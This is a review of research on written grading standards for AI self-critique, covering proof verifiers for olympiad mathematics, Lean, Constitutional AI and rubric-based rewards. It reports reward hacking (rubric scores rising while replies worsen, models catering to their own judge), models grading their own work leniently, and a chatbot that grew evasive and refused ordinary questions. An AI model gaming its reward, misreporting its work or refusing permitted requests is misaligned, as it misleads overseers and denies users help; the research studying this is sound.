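Models often struggle to find a faulty step, but since 2025 several systems have checked and revised their own written proofs well enough to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. The two best-documented systems give the checker a written grading standard, which seems to support the hypothesis that written criteria make self-critique work. But one also trains the checker, and both run it many times, which may also explain their results.

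### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade its own proofs before submitting them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give its grading rule:

- 1 for a completely correct proof that shows every step clearly;
- 0.5 for a generally correct proof with minor errors or omitted details;
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or severe omissions, or one that does not address the problem.

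A proof that cites a published result must also prove that result to score 1. The rule adds little to the word "correct" and does not define "minor" or "fatal", so the model had to learn the boundaries from graded examples.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample of the proofs. They then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade. If the mathematicians gave a proof the grade *s* and the verifier predicted *s′*, the verifier's reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

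This reward gives full marks to a verifier that correctly grades a bad proof 0 but invents the fault. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the resulting score. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier must accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. It therefore discourages only invented faults, and the reward for accurate grades has to discourage missed ones.

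Finally, the researchers trained a generator to write a proof and grade it by the same rule. Provided that the format is right, its reward is

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s′* − *s*|)*m*

Here *s* is the verifier's grade, *s′* is the generator's grade for its own proof, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-analysis. The table shows the reward when *m* is 1.

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
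|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The training always rewards the generator more for reporting a flaw in its proof than for omitting it, and rewards a better proof even more. Without this training, the generator tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. It could repair the flaws once the verifier had identified them, so its weakness was in finding them.

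On 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024, the trained generator could revise each proof up to seven times, stopping when it gave its own proof a grade of 1. The average grade, assigned by DeepSeek's own verifier, improved substantially with more revisions. The first prompt already contained the grading rule, so the improvement did not come from learning the standard during revision, as it may have in *RefineBench*. However, each revision also gave the model more tokens to work with, and some of these problems need more than the 128,000 tokens allowed in a single attempt.

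For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, writing an analysis each time. In each round, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and writes 512 new proofs. It stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks. Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

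Shao and colleagues don't report a run without the grading rule, or one in which an untrained verifier applies it. Their scores therefore show that the whole system works, but not how much the rule contributes.

### The Olympiad loop of Huang and Yang

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a similar result without training a model. An ordinary commercial model writes a solution, tries to improve it, then checks it and lists the faults in a report. An optional step removes false alarms from the report. The model then revises the solution and checks it again. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks.

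The checking prompt defines two kinds of fault and gives a procedure for each. A critical error breaks the chain of logic, for example by concluding from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* that *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. (With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, this would make 2 greater than 4.) The checker must explain the error, skip every later step that depends on it, and still examine independent parts, such as another case of the proof. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. The checker notes the gap, assumes the conclusion is true and continues, so the model also gets a report on the rest of the proof.

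With the loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. In tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competitions, the same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when each chose the best of 32 solutions it had written. MathArena also ran the published loop on a 2025 contest for university students, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

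Huang and Yang report running the procedure "some number of times", but not how many runs each solution took. In early runs, they gave Gemini hints to use induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. Gemini later solved both without hints, using more computation. Huang and Yang did not measure the checker's accuracy or try the loop without the two categories. Part of the gain may come from extra reasoning, because Gemini used almost all of its 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt and received a new budget at each step.

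### How the wording changes the verdict

The checking prompt has since been tested separately. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, compared it with two other prompts on 204 contest proofs. One of the two only asks for a step-by-step review, and the other lists grading rules, such as rejecting a proof that calls a difficult step trivial. In the table, each verdict is the majority of five, and all figures are percentages.

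| Prompt | Qwen3-30B: correct proofs accepted | Qwen3-30B: accepted proofs that are correct | GPT-OSS-120B: correct proofs accepted | GPT-OSS-120B: accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step review | 99.9 | 18.3 | 95.5 | 41.8 |
| List of grading rules | 100.0 | 22.9 | 99.2 | 46.3 |
| Two categories of fault | 87.1 | 57.6 | 45.1 | 94.1 |

The two-category prompt made Qwen a much better judge. It also made GPT-OSS's approval far more trustworthy, but GPT-OSS then rejected more than half of the correct proofs. In the revision formula, both *d* and *f* rose, whereas the hypothesis requires *d* to rise without *f*. A strict judge may still help a system that can make many attempts, because that system can lose some correct proofs but must not submit a wrong one.

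Newer models react similarly. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that the two-category prompt biased judges towards rejecting correct proofs and caused the largest drop in accuracy, 27.3% for GPT-5.2. The cause is more likely the prompt's demand that every step be rigorously justified than step-by-step checking itself, which they suggest makes a model overlook how the whole proof resolves an apparent problem. The general prompt in the table also goes step by step, and judges using it accepted almost every correct proof. No experiment has removed only the two categories from the prompt, so their own effect is unknown.

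More specific instructions worked better. Naik and colleagues examined the errors GPT-OSS-120B had missed and found that it sometimes repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing argument itself without reporting the gap. They used an AI coding agent to write general prompts to prevent these failures. One prompt tells the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was not trivial. The strictest prompt found 108 of 140 errors, and a set of 12 prompts together found nearly all of them, though some of these prompts also rejected many correct proofs.

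A second set, of eight prompts, balanced the two risks. It is run in 12 calls, and a proof passes if at least eight approve it. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and on incorrect ones, from 75.5% to 85.2%. Across the tests, it reduced both missed errors and false alarms. This is good evidence that written instructions can improve detection, because general prompts cannot reveal the solution to a particular problem. However, some of the gain may come from voting, because the ordinary judge made only one call.

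### Marking schemes and reference solutions

A marking scheme for one problem contains much more information than a general rule. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such a scheme helps models grade proofs, using 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then graded them with a marking scheme, a reference solution, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of proofs for which each model's grade was within one point of the experts' grade.

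| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6 | 39.9 | 70.0 | 62.7 |
| o4-mini | 49.5 | 61.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5 | 30.3 | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.0 | 50.4 | 39.7 |

The marking scheme alone added 18 to 35 points, and always helped more than the reference solution alone. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. The materials reduced o3's average error from 1.68 to 0.96 points, far more than taking the median of five runs, which reduced it from 0.98 to 0.93. Having o3 criticise and reconsider its own grading made little difference.

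But these marking schemes would give a model critiquing its own proof much of the answer. Gemini wrote them from the reference solutions, and the example in the paper awards points for each main idea of the proof in order, including the central pigeonhole argument. The experts used the same schemes, so a model could agree with them more closely simply by learning how many points each step was worth. o3's accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues gave it a different scheme for the same problem.

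How a scheme divides the points matters less for a yes-or-no verdict than for a grade. Mahdavi and colleagues asked models for such verdicts on 429 of these proofs. Adding the scheme raised GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score, which combines the two percentages in the earlier table, from 76.0 to 79.9, and Qwen3-30B's from 54.8 to 70.8. On the other 204 proofs, a scheme raised Qwen's score by 2.1 points and lowered GPT-OSS's by 1.7. A scheme therefore helps a model tell a valid proof from an invalid one less than the large gains in grading suggest.

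The gains were small for planted errors too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 proofs by inserting subtle mistakes into correct solutions. They measured how well models' grades agreed with human grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Giving the models both a marking scheme and a reference solution raised the average of 14 models by 0.06. Without them, the best model scored 0.53, while two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Some small models did worse with the added material because they could not follow the reference solution. A marking scheme makes it easy to see that a proof never reaches the main idea, but these proofs were mostly copies of good ones, so the grader still had to find the broken step.

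Which material helps most also depends on the subject. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of computer-science exams, removing the reference solution raised one model's average error from 1.23 to 1.63 points, while removing the rubric's breakdown of points made almost no difference.

Graders who share a rubric may still apply it differently. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, but the graduates and a language model agreed on only 67%. The model often found a real mistake and then judged it more harshly, because the rubric left graders to decide what counted as "major" or "minor". It also penalised students for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip.

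As in other judging tasks, some models favoured their own work. Ma and colleagues had three models grade proofs by all three, using both materials, and each model graded its own proofs least accurately. On average, Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many and o3's proofs 0.09 too few. However, o3 graded its own proofs slightly too harshly.

### Training and repetition

Training a model to check proofs can work about as well as wording its prompt carefully. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 proofs with human verdicts, using the list of grading rules as the prompt. Its F1 score on the 204 contest proofs rose from 37.2 to 68.8, almost the same as the 69.3 that the untrained model reached with the two-category prompt. Either method made the model stricter. Training with the two-category prompt gave 65.4, so combining the methods brought no further gain.

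Training did not seem to make the judge better at recognizing correct mathematics. The researchers also tested it on solutions to problems with known numerical answers, and half of these solutions had the right answer. Before training, 60.4% of the solutions it accepted were right, and afterwards 62.6% were, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of right solutions that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. It had probably learned to detect missing justifications more than mathematical errors. DeepSeek's verifier may have learned more, since it trained over several rounds and had to report faults that the meta-verifier accepted as real.

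Repetition helps because a checker that misses a flaw once may catch it the next time. If it misses a certain flaw 30% of the time, and its checks are independent, the chance that the flaw survives five checks is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But repetition also makes false alarms more likely, just as a long checklist does. With a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, a correct proof would pass all 64 checks 53% of the time. DeepSeek's stopping rule therefore needs a verifier that very rarely reports faults that don't exist, and the meta-verifier is meant to provide that.

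Repeated checks by one model are not independent, because the model can make the same mistake every time. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard problems, all with critical errors, and it accepted seven. Taking a majority vote of five judgements did not fix this, and neither did providing a reference solution. One problem is to find every *k* for which the sum of the *k*th powers of the binomial coefficients of *n* is always divisible by *n* + 1. The flawed proof counts tables of zeros and ones by matching them with coloured polygons. It relies on the match being one to one, but each table matches *n* + 1 polygons. For *n* = 2 and *k* = 2, there are 6 tables and 18 polygons. GPT-5 called the matching clear without testing it on a small case. Its standard of proof was not the problem, since any mathematician would reject a false one-to-one match.

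The competition results therefore seem to owe less to the general written standard than to repetition and the ability of the underlying models. Strict wording or training can set the threshold for accepting a proof, and Huang and Yang show that a strong model can succeed without special training. Both systems use a lot of computing to check and revise proofs, but neither paper separates the effect of that effort from the effect of the standard. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that combines the same elements. It uses two specially trained versions of a model alongside the original to write, check and refine proofs in ordinary language. The system scored 30 out of 42 points at IMO 2026, just enough for gold.

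### Formal proof as the limiting case

Checking a formal proof requires no judgement from the grader. The author writes the statement and every step in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, stresses in *Lean* that users have to trust only a small core program, and that others can check an exported proof independently. In the revision formula, *d* is one and *f* is zero, apart from bugs in the checker.

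Lean is an outside source of feedback, which Kamoi and colleagues distinguish from self-critique. A model that knew all of Lean's rules could still misapply them, so Lean's reliability comes as much from the program that applies the rules as from the rules being explicit. A perfect checker also does not supply the proof. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, the same number as their own system and Huang and Yang's loop.

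A formal checker also leaves implicit the standard that the formal statement must mean what the user intended. With Axiom's prover, described in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), a model translates the problem into Lean and proves it, and a separate program verifies each step. That program cannot check whether the translation is faithful. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation of a problem about differences could therefore state a different theorem, and the checker would accept a valid proof of it.

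When the formal statement is right, a formal proof spares readers most of the checking. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says this relieves a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. But many AI proofs still come only in ordinary language. The solutions to ten open problems that OpenAI announced in August 2026 all had Lean certificates, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. But about 45% of the much larger set of manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October came with computer-checkable code, as the Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

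Formal checking can also help train verifiers for ordinary proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label every step of 10,634 natural-language proofs, then trains verifiers on the labels. These verifiers did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained on PRM800K, a set of human labels, and they don't need Lean once trained. But the proofs in the two training sets differ, so the improvement may come partly from training on proofs rather than from more accurate labels.

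## Principles and rubrics as a training signal

DeepSeek's proof writer learned from a verifier that applied a written grading rule. In this approach, one model judges answers against written criteria, and another model, or a later version of the same one, learns from the judgments. Developers have used it since 2022 to make chatbots less harmful, and more recently to improve medical advice, scientific explanations and replies to everyday requests.

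Leakage is less of a problem in training because the trained model answers new prompts without the checklist and can't copy from it. A judge that has the answer therefore just gives better feedback. Successful training shows that the criteria led to useful verdicts, but not that the model could have reached those verdicts without outside information.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues began with a model they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In the first of two stages, they gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model criticised and rewrote its reply to each prompt four times, each time according to one of 16 written principles drawn at random. The researchers then used the revisions, together with ordinary helpful replies, to fine-tune a model that had not yet had any chatbot training.

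In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt. A feedback model read both, along with a principle from a second set of 16, and chose the less harmful reply. The researchers used these choices and human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model to score individual replies. They then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to write replies that score highly.

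Crowdworkers who compared replies found the final chatbot less harmful than one trained with human labels of harm. After the first stage, which trained the model only on revisions, it was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the one trained with human labels. It surpassed the latter only in the second stage, where the feedback model chooses between two replies and doesn't have to revise either.

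### What the comparisons isolate

Bai and colleagues also varied parts of the first stage. They scored the revisions with preference models trained on human feedback.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of revisions, from none to four | The list of principles | Harmlessness rose with each revision, and helpfulness fell |
| Number of principles in the list | One principle at every step | No significant effect on harmlessness |
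| A written critique before the revision, or none | A revision prompt that names the harms | Critiques helped small models and made no noticeable difference to large ones |

The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes. Bai and colleagues warn that their preference models are less reliable at high scores, so the steady rise in scores over four revisions may exaggerate the benefit.

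The critiques were often wrong. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery shop, and the draft gives tips. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the second critique calls this revision perfect. The third critique is that the reply doesn't mention that theft is illegal, although it does. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user had not mentioned a child. The system had presumably drawn the principle about children. The last revision leaves out any mention of illegality.

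None of the three comparisons includes a condition without written criteria. A typical revision prompt asks the model to remove anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", so a model that skips the critique still sees the criteria. The third comparison therefore measures only the benefit of writing a critique before revising, which was close to zero for large models. The second mostly tests the effect of varying the principles, because the model saw one at a time however long the list was. The first doesn't separate the effect of additional criteria from that of additional attempts.

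The experiment lacks a control in which the prompt asks only for a better reply. A model trained purely to be helpful might respond to that prompt by giving better advice on shoplifting. If so, the principles were essential in this experiment because the model needed them to know what kind of revision the developers wanted. Once it knew that, it may have needed little help finding the faults.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

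If principles mainly convey what the developer wants, a short hint might work as well as a long list, provided the model has already learned what the hint implies. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested this on five traits they wanted to discourage in a chatbot: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication; insistence on an identity of its own; and risk-seeking.

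The researchers wrote four principles for each trait in the specific condition. For the broad condition, they replaced all of these with nine versions of the idea that the chatbot should do what is best for humanity. The same feedback model judged the same questions and pairs of replies in both conditions, so only the principles differed. The researchers then trained a preference model with 175 billion parameters on each set of verdicts. They tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and at least one risky one, and counted how often the harmless answer scored higher.

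The specific principles did slightly better on average, although the broad ones came close on some traits. The broad principles did worst on the chatbot's insistence on its own identity, where the judge preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity, so a judge has less reason to infer it from the principle.

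The order reversed on ordinary harmful content, where the broad principles beat the specific ones because rules about power and self-preservation don't cover insults or dangerous advice. The test used 500 pairs of replies in which four crowdworkers had agreed on which reply was less harmful. When Kundu and colleagues also used a wider range of training questions, their preference model beat one trained on human labels of harm.

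Preference models with 52 billion parameters or fewer learned to recognise ordinary harm fairly well, but the broad principles worked for the five traits only at 175 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained on the same verdicts from the feedback model, so the smaller ones failed to learn a distinction that was already in their training data.

The broad condition was less vague than its summary suggests. Several of the nine versions contrast the good of humanity with the AI's own interests, which comes close to naming self-preservation and the desire for power. The experiment shows that a capable model can infer much of what a broad standard leaves unstated. But it had no condition in which the feedback model judged the replies without any principle, so it doesn't show how well the model would have done without one.

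A model can introduce bias when it interprets a general principle. Kundu and colleagues point out that the model's reading of "good for humanity" depends on its training data, so it is tied to a particular culture and may vary by language. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that such a bias is hard to notice before the model is in use. With a specific principle, readers can at least see what the developer chose.

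### Explained values and fixed rules

Anthropic, which produced both studies, has since moved from short lists of principles to a long document that gives its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for a user to talk the model out of following them. But rules can't cover every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose. The document therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where mistakes would be very harmful, and otherwise explains what the model should weigh.

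Askell and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. They think that Claude is capable enough to use its judgement, as an experienced professional would, and that explained values generalise better than unexplained constraints. For example, if training taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when that doesn't serve the user, Claude might generalise the rule into a habit of protecting itself at the user's expense. They present the claim about generalisation as their current understanding of how training works, and don't report an experiment that compares the two kinds of document.

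The document also tells Claude to meet unwritten requirements. For example, a programmer who asks for a bug fix presumably wants the code to stay in the same language. Rules can hardly list every such expectation, which is an argument for relying on judgement. But written standards are useful to a critic mainly because violations are easy to spot, and violations of explained values are somewhat harder to spot. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document both to generate training data and to rank responses. Ranking requires a judge to apply the document.

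Judges can also apply a rule differently when it is part of a long document. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave models one rule at a time, then the same rule within a larger set. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke OpenAI's rule on regulated advice when it read only that rule, but found no major violation when it read OpenAI's full set of rules.

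The judges were nearly always more lenient with the larger set, and every model became less consistent as the set grew. Prompts that structured the judge's reasoning did not reliably help, but clearer rules and training the judge further did. A longer list of rules can therefore lower *d* in the revision formula, the opposite of what the list's author intends. Bai and colleagues avoided this because their feedback model read only one principle per comparison.

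### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

A constitution is written before anyone knows the prompt, while a rubric usually applies to one prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat the two as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. To turn a rubric into a reward, a judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

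*r* = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *vᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 4 for recognising an emergency and 1 for mentioning the usual treatment. A reply that misses only the diagnosis scores (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5.

Two papers from 2025 made rubric-based rewards popular. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues compared them with rewards based on an overall rating of each reply, and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* reports that the rubrics did better. This result doesn't show whether the gain came from dividing the judgement into parts or from answers contained in the rubrics.

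In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues extract a checklist from each instruction and have both language models and programs score the replies against it. A reward model instead learns human preferences from examples, without a written standard. The two methods therefore differ in whether the standard is explicit, but they also use different judges. A program that counts words would be more accurate than a reward model even if both had the same standard.

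Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, also from 2025, comes closest to self-critique in the strict sense, because the model judges its own outputs against rubrics. A model can miss the same fault when judging an output that it missed when writing it, so higher scores from itself would be weak evidence of improvement until another judge confirmed them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, test more cleanly what the criteria contribute. They trained the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base, several times with the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and changed only the rubrics. In one version, GPT-4.1 wrote each rubric from the prompt alone. In the others, it also compared pairs of replies from stronger models and added what made one reply better than the other to the rubric. "Good" replies came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from a range of leading models.

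The first two columns of results show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's reply over one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. The last column gives the score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. All figures are percentages.

| Training | General requests | Medical questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 10.8 | 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no rubric | 29.6 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
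| Rubric from the prompt alone | 29.7 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Plus one good pair | 32.8 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Plus one great pair | 33.1 | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Plus four great pairs | 34.7 | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Plus four great and diverse pairs | 35.1 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Training with a rubric written from the prompt alone did no better than supervised fine-tuning, and on medical questions it did worse. Revising the rubric by comparing strong replies then added 12.7 points on medical questions and about 5 on each of the other two measures. Since the judge stayed the same, the difference came from the content of the criteria. GPT-4.1 drew much of that content from stronger models' replies, which revealed what its first rubric had missed. This fits the earlier finding that models leave important requirements out of the criteria they write for themselves.

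### How much of the rubric a model keeps

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* describes a training method that uses rubrics without a judge. A frozen copy of the model reads the prompt and its rubric, while the model in training reads only the prompt and writes a reply. At each word, training moves the model's prediction closer to the copy's, so the model learns to write as if it had seen the rubric.

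The researchers compared self-distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge and scored 16 replies to each prompt. Averaged over four Qwen models and two tests per subject, self-distillation raised scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, while reinforcement learning raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. The difference was negligible, but reinforcement learning needed about a million calls to the judge for medicine alone. With a stronger judge, reinforcement learning sometimes did better than self-distillation.

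These gains are much smaller than those from putting the rubric in the prompt, which raised Qwen-2.5-7B's medical score by 45 points. When the same model answered new medical questions without a rubric, its score was 11.9 points higher after self-distillation and 10.4 points higher after reinforcement learning. Roughly three quarters of the benefit seems to have been lost when the rubric was removed, although the two measurements used different judges and questions. The training may have been inefficient. Another possible explanation is that most of a rubric's value lies in facts about one question, such as the name of a disease, that don't help answer other questions.

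### Criteria that teach nothing

A model may learn nothing from a criterion even if the judge applies it perfectly. In these studies, reinforcement learning typically has the model write several replies to a prompt, then makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Here is an invented medical case with four replies.

| Criterion and weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
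|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right illness (4) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends the right test (3) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asks about pregnancy (2) | No | No | No | No |
| Warns about a drug interaction (1) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Score | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No reply asks about pregnancy, so that criterion doesn't affect which replies score above the average of 0.55. The model can't learn to ask from these replies, however important the question is. Only reply D warns about the drug interaction, but it scores below average for other reasons, so training makes the whole reply less likely, including the warning.

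*Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation*, a paper from July 2026, calls a criterion unexplored if every reply misses it, and suppressed if a reply meets it but scores low overall. Suppressed criteria affected more than 57% of training samples, with an average of 1.8 per sample. For unexplored criteria, the paper's method, CriPO, shows a copy of the model the missed criterion and trains the model to reproduce the missing behaviour. For suppressed criteria, it finds the words that met the criterion in a low-scoring reply and rewards them separately. CriPO outperformed ordinary rubric training in medicine and science, and needed about half as many training steps. Ordinary rubric training was evidently wasting some criteria because of how it combined the scores.

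### When the score rises and the replies get worse

In an extended training run on medical questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the rubric score kept rising while the replies got worse. When the rubric was written from the prompt alone, or refined with a single pair of replies, GPT-4.1's preference for the trained model's replies peaked early and fell quickly after about 60 steps. When the rubric was refined with four pairs of high-quality, diverse replies, the decline began only after about 160 steps. Training scores rose similarly in every case, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the decline.

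Their explanation starts from a standard result about this kind of training. If π₀(*y*) is the probability of reply *y* before training and *r*(*y*) its reward, the ideal trained model gives it a probability of

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where a smaller β lets training move the model further from its earlier behaviour. Because of the exponential, the highest-scoring replies soon dominate. Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before training and that β is 0.1. The top tenth of replies then supplies 63% of what the trained model writes.

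A rubric's mistakes in ranking the best replies matter much more than its mistakes in ranking poor ones. If a rubric reversed the order of the better half of replies, heavy training would drive the model towards replies of median quality, because those would score highest. A rubric that ranks only the top tenth correctly does almost as well as a perfect one once training has moved the model far enough.

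Rubrics are less reliable for comparing replies from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues measured how often rubrics written from the prompt alone favored the same reply as a reference judge. They matched the judge on 66.2% of pairs from the untrained base model but only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The researchers counted ties as failures, and two good replies can easily tie by meeting every item. Refining the rubrics raised the Qwen3-8B figure to between 42% and 49%.

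This experiment shows that a model can train too long on a rubric, but not that it learned to exploit the rubric's wording. A rubric that can't separate good replies from excellent ones would be enough to cause the decline. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* summarises more direct evidence of exploitation from Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained models against one judge and had a panel of leading models from other families assess the results. The trained models increasingly catered to their own judge's preferences and received high scores from it, but not from the panel.

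Other side effects are easier to see. When Bai and colleagues trained their chatbot for too long, it became too harsh with users and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many replies. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies, which seemed to help. In the comparison between self-distillation and reinforcement learning, the judge's rewards made the Qwen-2.5 models much more long-winded, but the added length didn't consistently improve their scores in science.

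Researchers have used several measures to check whether a higher training score means better replies.

| Independent measure | Where it was used | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers choose between two replies | Bai and colleagues, Kundu and colleagues | The result depends on their instructions |
| A model trained on human ratings scores the harm in a conversation | Bai and colleagues, Kundu and colleagues | A refusal to engage can score well |
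| A model that did not score the training replies picks the better one | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics |
| A different judge applies rubrics to new questions | *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* | A reply can still satisfy the rubric without being better |
| A panel of models from other families compares replies | Mahmoud and colleagues | Models may share the same tastes |

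Two of these measures can give conflicting results for the same chatbot. Kundu and colleagues trained one only on the nine broad principles, which included no instruction to be helpful, and used no data on helpfulness. After about 250 steps, the chatbot began to avoid questions. In one reply, it declined even to discuss a hypothetical threat to its survival and recommended asking a human expert. The researchers had told crowdworkers to mark down evasive replies when both options were harmless, and the chatbot's ratings for helpfulness and eventually harmlessness fell. Yet on the model that scores harm, it was rated the most harmless of the three chatbots in the study.
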